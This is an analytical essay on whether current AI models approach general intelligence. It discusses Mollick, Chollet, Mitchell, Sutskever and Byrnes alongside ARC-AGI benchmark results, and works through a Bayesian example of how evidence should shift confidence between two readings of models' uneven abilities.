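Mollick reaches a more cautious verdict after his trials of Claude Fable 5.2. He defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. By that standard he calls Fable "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

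In one trial, he asked Fable for the most impressive thing he could show his readers. From that single prompt, it made a short film in code, with a twist ending, and he judged the film to be on the level of a human expert using code alone. He also concludes that the unevenness is harder to describe now that it is no longer about simple errors or invented facts.

Fable 5.2's score of 73.7% on Humanity's First Exam shows that it still makes simple errors. Mollick's observation could also be accurate, because the exam allowed no tools, while Mollick let Fable run code and have other agents check its work. Fable may still make mistakes on individual questions but catch most of them before it delivers a finished product.

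Mollick's definition also uses "most" twice, so a system could meet it and still fail badly at a large minority of tasks. Supporters of both readings could accept the label "Jagged AGI", but they would disagree about whether Fable could master the remaining tasks without a developer first training it on each kind.

### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and he is the best-known critic of treating a large stock of skills as general intelligence. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that the pursuit of ever larger models blurred the line between the two. As late as 2025, he wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

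He accepts that an AI system can have more than memorised skill. In a post that Willison quotes, he writes that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems. But he adds that passing the test is little evidence of how close a system is to human intelligence.

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his predicted date for AGI earlier. ARC Prize still did not describe Astra as AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

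The foundation's list of results suggests that Chollet's distinction still describes many models, though perhaps no longer the best ones. The table shows scores that ARC Prize listed in October and November 2026. Versions 1 and 2 are grid puzzles, and version 3 is the set of games.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
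| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

The last three models do well on the puzzles but fail almost completely at the games, as one would expect if they had learned the puzzle format without becoming much better at learning in general. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, which squares any inefficiency, and from the games' much longer sequences of moves. The top two models show no such drop, though their developers' memory features appear to have raised their game scores.

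Whether Astra learned the games efficiently depends on whether experience before the first move counts. ARC Prize found that Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, on average. That figure leaves out any practice on similar games Astra had during training. The human testers also had earlier experience, since people explore objects from infancy and many have played video games. Chollet's standard would include all this experience, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra had.

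Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, also thinks the result was important. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and is pleased that it writes down the rules of a game in symbols, an approach he had urged for nearly a decade. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and suspects that Astra will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

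Other scores give some early support to his doubt. According to Pixel Magazine, Astra scored 61 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of knowledge, code and reading, exactly the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in the standard harness, its score on ARC-AGI-3 was about eight times Sol's. Astra also lost about 80 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. In the usual Elo formula, the chance that a judge prefers the lower-rated model's work is:

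1 / (1 + 10^(80/400)) = 0.39

If the 80 points are the difference between Astra and Sol, judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's only 39% of the time. A large gain in the general ability to learn should have raised these scores as well. But Astra ranked clearly first on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, though the index had only one programming result for Astra at the time. So the early evidence on whether the gain carried over is mixed.

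### Mitchell, Sutskever and Byrnes on how models learn

In a Yale Review essay on jagged intelligence, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute looks at how models fail as well as how often. People make mistakes too, but models make bizarre and unpredictable ones, and Mitchell points out that these have persisted as the systems improved. She concludes that if models have an internal picture of the world, it is not like ours.

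Mitchell connects this to how models learn. People seek out information, intervene in the world and care about what happens to them, whereas pretraining teaches a network to predict the next word. She cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. Leading models now also learn from images and from practice with rewards, so even if LeCun and Browning were right, their argument doesn't rule out general intelligence in these models.

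The essay appeared in June 2026, three months before Astra explored the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than most people needed. A network that began by predicting text can evidently learn to seek information, at least in a small game. Mitchell's example of the undersized kiwis is also weaker evidence now, because some later models are good at ignoring irrelevant details.

Her argument about work has held up better. A job is more than a set of tasks, because the person doing it has to understand how the tasks fit together and adapt when something changes. She quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study technology's effects on society and argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less likely it is to resemble complex professional work. If they are right, even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not refute most of her case.

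Sutskever said in autumn 2025, before the 2026 results, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." This could mean that a model needs far more examples than a person to learn the same thing, or that what it learns carries over less reliably to new cases. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to unpublished physics problems are evidence against the second claim, at least within physics. They are not evidence against the first, because Astra had probably read far more physics than any physicist could in a lifetime.

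Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, attributes such a difference to a learning algorithm that the human brain runs and language models lack. People invented language, farming and science without an earlier civilisation to copy, whereas a language model gets most of its abilities from text in which people had already worked things out. If he is right, more text would give a model more skills but not the algorithm that created them.

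Training with verifiable rewards is a partial answer to Byrnes, because a model can discover methods that nobody has written down. But this learning happens before release, on tasks that developers choose, and the model's weights stay fixed afterward. ARC-AGI-3 is too short to test his claim properly, since human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session. A better test would give a group of models several months to try to build a new field of knowledge, starting with no human writing about it.

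### Whether a profile unlike ours can be near or far

Morris and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the frontier of AI abilities "is, and will likely remain, jagged", a forecast that fits neither reading in its simplest form. They think AGI is still a useful idea if it means a rising minimum level across all abilities, with some abilities far above that minimum, so a human-level system doesn't have to be human-like.

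This also means that a system could change society long before its weakest abilities reach the level of general intelligence, if its strongest abilities are in the right areas. Morris and colleagues acknowledge the opposite possibility, that unevenness is temporary because a sufficiently advanced system might be able to teach itself whatever it still lacked.

One can object that if a model's profile of abilities is alien to ours, the model is neither near to human intelligence nor far from it, just as a submarine is neither near to swimming nor far from it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the Nature comment, similarly suggests that the answer to the comment's question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

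The objection is right about how similar a model is to a person, but similarity and shortfall are different quantities. Suppose there are only two abilities, measured in human standard deviations above or below the average adult. An invented early model scores 3 on the first and −1 on the second, and its successor scores 6 and −0.5. An average adult scores 0 on both, so the straight-line distance from that adult is:

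early model: √(3² + 1²) = 3.2

later model: √(6² + 0.5²) = 6.0

The later model is almost twice as far from the adult as the early one, because its strength has grown so much. But its shortfall, the amount by which it falls below the adult, has halved from 1 to 0.5. So a model can become less like people while getting closer to general intelligence.

Whether a model falls short still depends on the choice of abilities. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues mention the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. Nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they can't do this. The example is a good reason to leave out abilities that people don't have, but not abilities that nearly every adult has, such as counting four mugs.

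A model's shortfall on a stated list of tasks that people can do is a meaningful quantity, even if the model does the tasks in a strange way, as long as memorised answers don't inflate its scores.

### A worked example with even starting odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in the two readings. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the gaps reading is correct, divided by its probability if the different-competence reading is correct:

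new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 2 doubles the odds in favour of the gaps reading, 0.5 halves them, and 1 leaves them unchanged. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured these probabilities. The example also assumes that one of the two readings is correct.

Someone with no preference gives each reading a probability of 50%, so the starting odds are 1. The first piece of evidence is that models have uneven abilities. Both readings make this very likely, since a system with gaps has an uneven profile, and a system with a stock of trained skills will be strong where it has trained and weak elsewhere. If the probability of uneven abilities is 95% under the gaps reading and 99% under the different-competence reading, the ratio is 0.96 and the probability of the gaps reading falls from 50%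 to 49%.

The five questions that can separate the readings matter more. In the next table, a defender of each reading picks the evidence that most helps their case and chooses a ratio for it.

| Question | Gaps defender's evidence | Ratio | Different-competence defender's evidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do failures survive fair testing? | The best models solved every family of elementary questions at least once | 2 | Three companies' models misjudged the bookshelf on every attempt | 0.8 |
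| Do successes survive novelty? | Models solved unpublished physics problems and unfamiliar games | 4 | Developers can train heavily on problems with definite answers | 1 |
| Do gaps have separate causes? | Poor image encoding and missing long-term memory have different remedies | 1.5 | The car wash mistake suggests that poor generalisation is a common cause | 0.5 |
| Do abilities rise together? | One general factor explains most of the variance | 1.2 | Developers improve many separate skills at once | 1 |
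| Does fixing one gap help with others? | Keeping a model's reasoning between moves helped across many games | 1.5 | Astra's gain on games did not carry over to professional work | 0.4 |

The gaps defender multiplies 2 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.5 and gets odds of 21.6 to 1 for the gaps reading, a probability of 96%. The different-competence defender multiplies 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 and gets odds of 0.16 to 1, a probability of 14%. Neither chose an extreme ratio for any question, but their five moderate differences in judgement multiply to a 135-fold difference in odds.

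### Why related evidence must not count twice

We can multiply the ratios only if each piece of evidence adds information beyond the earlier pieces. Suppose a critic treats each of 100 elementary failures as separate evidence with a ratio of 0.96. Multiplying these ratios lowers the probability of the gaps reading from 50% to below 2%, although each failure is very weak evidence. But once we know that a model has an uneven profile and that millions of people are looking for its mistakes, a list of 100 failures is nearly certain under either reading, so the list as a whole should get a ratio close to 1.

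Both defenders in the example make a milder version of this error. The gaps defender counts the ARC-AGI-3 games twice, once as a success on unfamiliar tasks and once as a remedy that helped across many of them. Keeping only the first removes a factor of 1.5. The different-competence defender also counts poor generalisation twice, as the common cause of the gaps and as the reason gains don't spread. Keeping only the stronger ratio, 0.4, removes the factor of 0.5.

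How strongly repeated successes support the gaps reading also depends on which version of the different-competence reading it is compared with. In the broad version, models do badly on anything far from their training examples. In the narrow version, they generalise well only where a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving an unpublished physics problem if the gaps reading is right, 20% if the broad version is right and 80% if the narrow version is right. The gaps defender gets a ratio of 4 by comparing the gaps reading with the broad version alone, and the other defender gets a ratio of 1 by comparing it with the narrow version alone.

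If the two versions were equally plausible beforehand, success had an average probability of 50% on the different-competence reading. The ratio for one success is therefore 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. But that success also makes the narrow version four times as likely as the broad one, which raises the probability of another success on the different-competence reading to:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The second success has a ratio of only 0.8/0.68, about 1.2, and later ones have ratios still closer to 1. The combined ratio never exceeds 2, however many such successes there are, because they eliminate only the broad version. They are just as likely under the narrow version as under the gaps reading. In this example, another hundred proofs would barely change the balance between the two readings, but a few clear successes in work without checkable answers could change it a lot.

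Both defenders should therefore use a ratio of about 2 for novelty. The next table shows how the corrections change their results.

| | Gaps defender | Different-competence defender |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratios | 21.6 to 1 (96%) | 0.16 to 1 (14%) |
| Related evidence counted once | 14.4 to 1 (94%) | 0.32 to 1 (24%) |
| Also a ratio of 2 for novelty | 7.2 to 1 (88%) | 0.64 to 1 (39%) |

Their odds now differ by a factor of about 11, down from 135. Most of the remaining gap comes from their disagreements about causes and transfer (a factor of 3.75) and about how to judge the failures (a factor of 2.5). Their disagreement about whether abilities rise together adds very little.

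### Why passing and failing a test count differently

Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* quotes Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3. He said that solving the benchmark would not mean we have AGI, but that as long as it remained unsolved, we could be very confident we don't. His position is consistent with Bayes' rule, though it may sound as if AI can only lose.

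Suppose a system with general ability would pass a test 95% of the time and a system without it 40% of the time. A pass then favours general ability by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4 to 1, while a failure counts against it by 0.60/0.05, or 12 to 1. The pass is weaker evidence, but it must still raise our confidence if a failure would lower it.

The ratios also depend on how developers prepare for the test. If they practised on so many similar games that even a system without general ability would pass 80% of the time, the ratio for a pass would be only about 1.2.

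Bad testing conditions make a failure weaker evidence in the same way. OpenAI found that changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. If a system with general ability would have failed half the time under the original settings, a failure under those settings would have a ratio of 0.5/0.6, close to 1. The near-zero scores of spring 2026 were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed.

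### Observations that would separate the readings best

An observation is useful if it is much more likely under one reading than under the other. The table compares four observations that researchers could make, again with illustrative numbers.

| Observation | Probability on the gaps reading | Probability on the different-competence reading | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
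| Training on one visual skill improves related, untrained skills at least half as much | 70% | 15% | 4.7 | 0.35 |
| With its own notes, a model learns an unfamiliar job over several weeks about as well as a new employee | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.53 |
| Scores on existing benchmarks keep rising | 95% | 90% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Someone finds another elementary failure | 99% | 99% | 1 | 1 |

The transfer test is informative whatever the result. Laboratories could run it fairly easily, because they know what is in the training data and can leave related skills out. The result would also be evidence about whether the gaps have a common cause, which is the defenders' largest remaining disagreement.

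Success in an unfamiliar job would be even stronger evidence for the gaps reading, but failure would be weaker evidence against it, since a single gap, such as missing long-term memory, might be the cause. The job should have no automatic score and be unlike anything developers have built training tasks for, because otherwise the narrow version of the different-competence reading would predict success too. Testers would also have to give a human beginner the same instructions, time and access to colleagues.

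The next version of ARC-AGI, whose tasks require invention, may fall between these tests and an ordinary benchmark. It will presumably still have a scoring rule, and developers will be able to build similar tasks for practice once they have seen the format. The most informative scores will come from the first models tested, before developers have had time to build those practice tasks.
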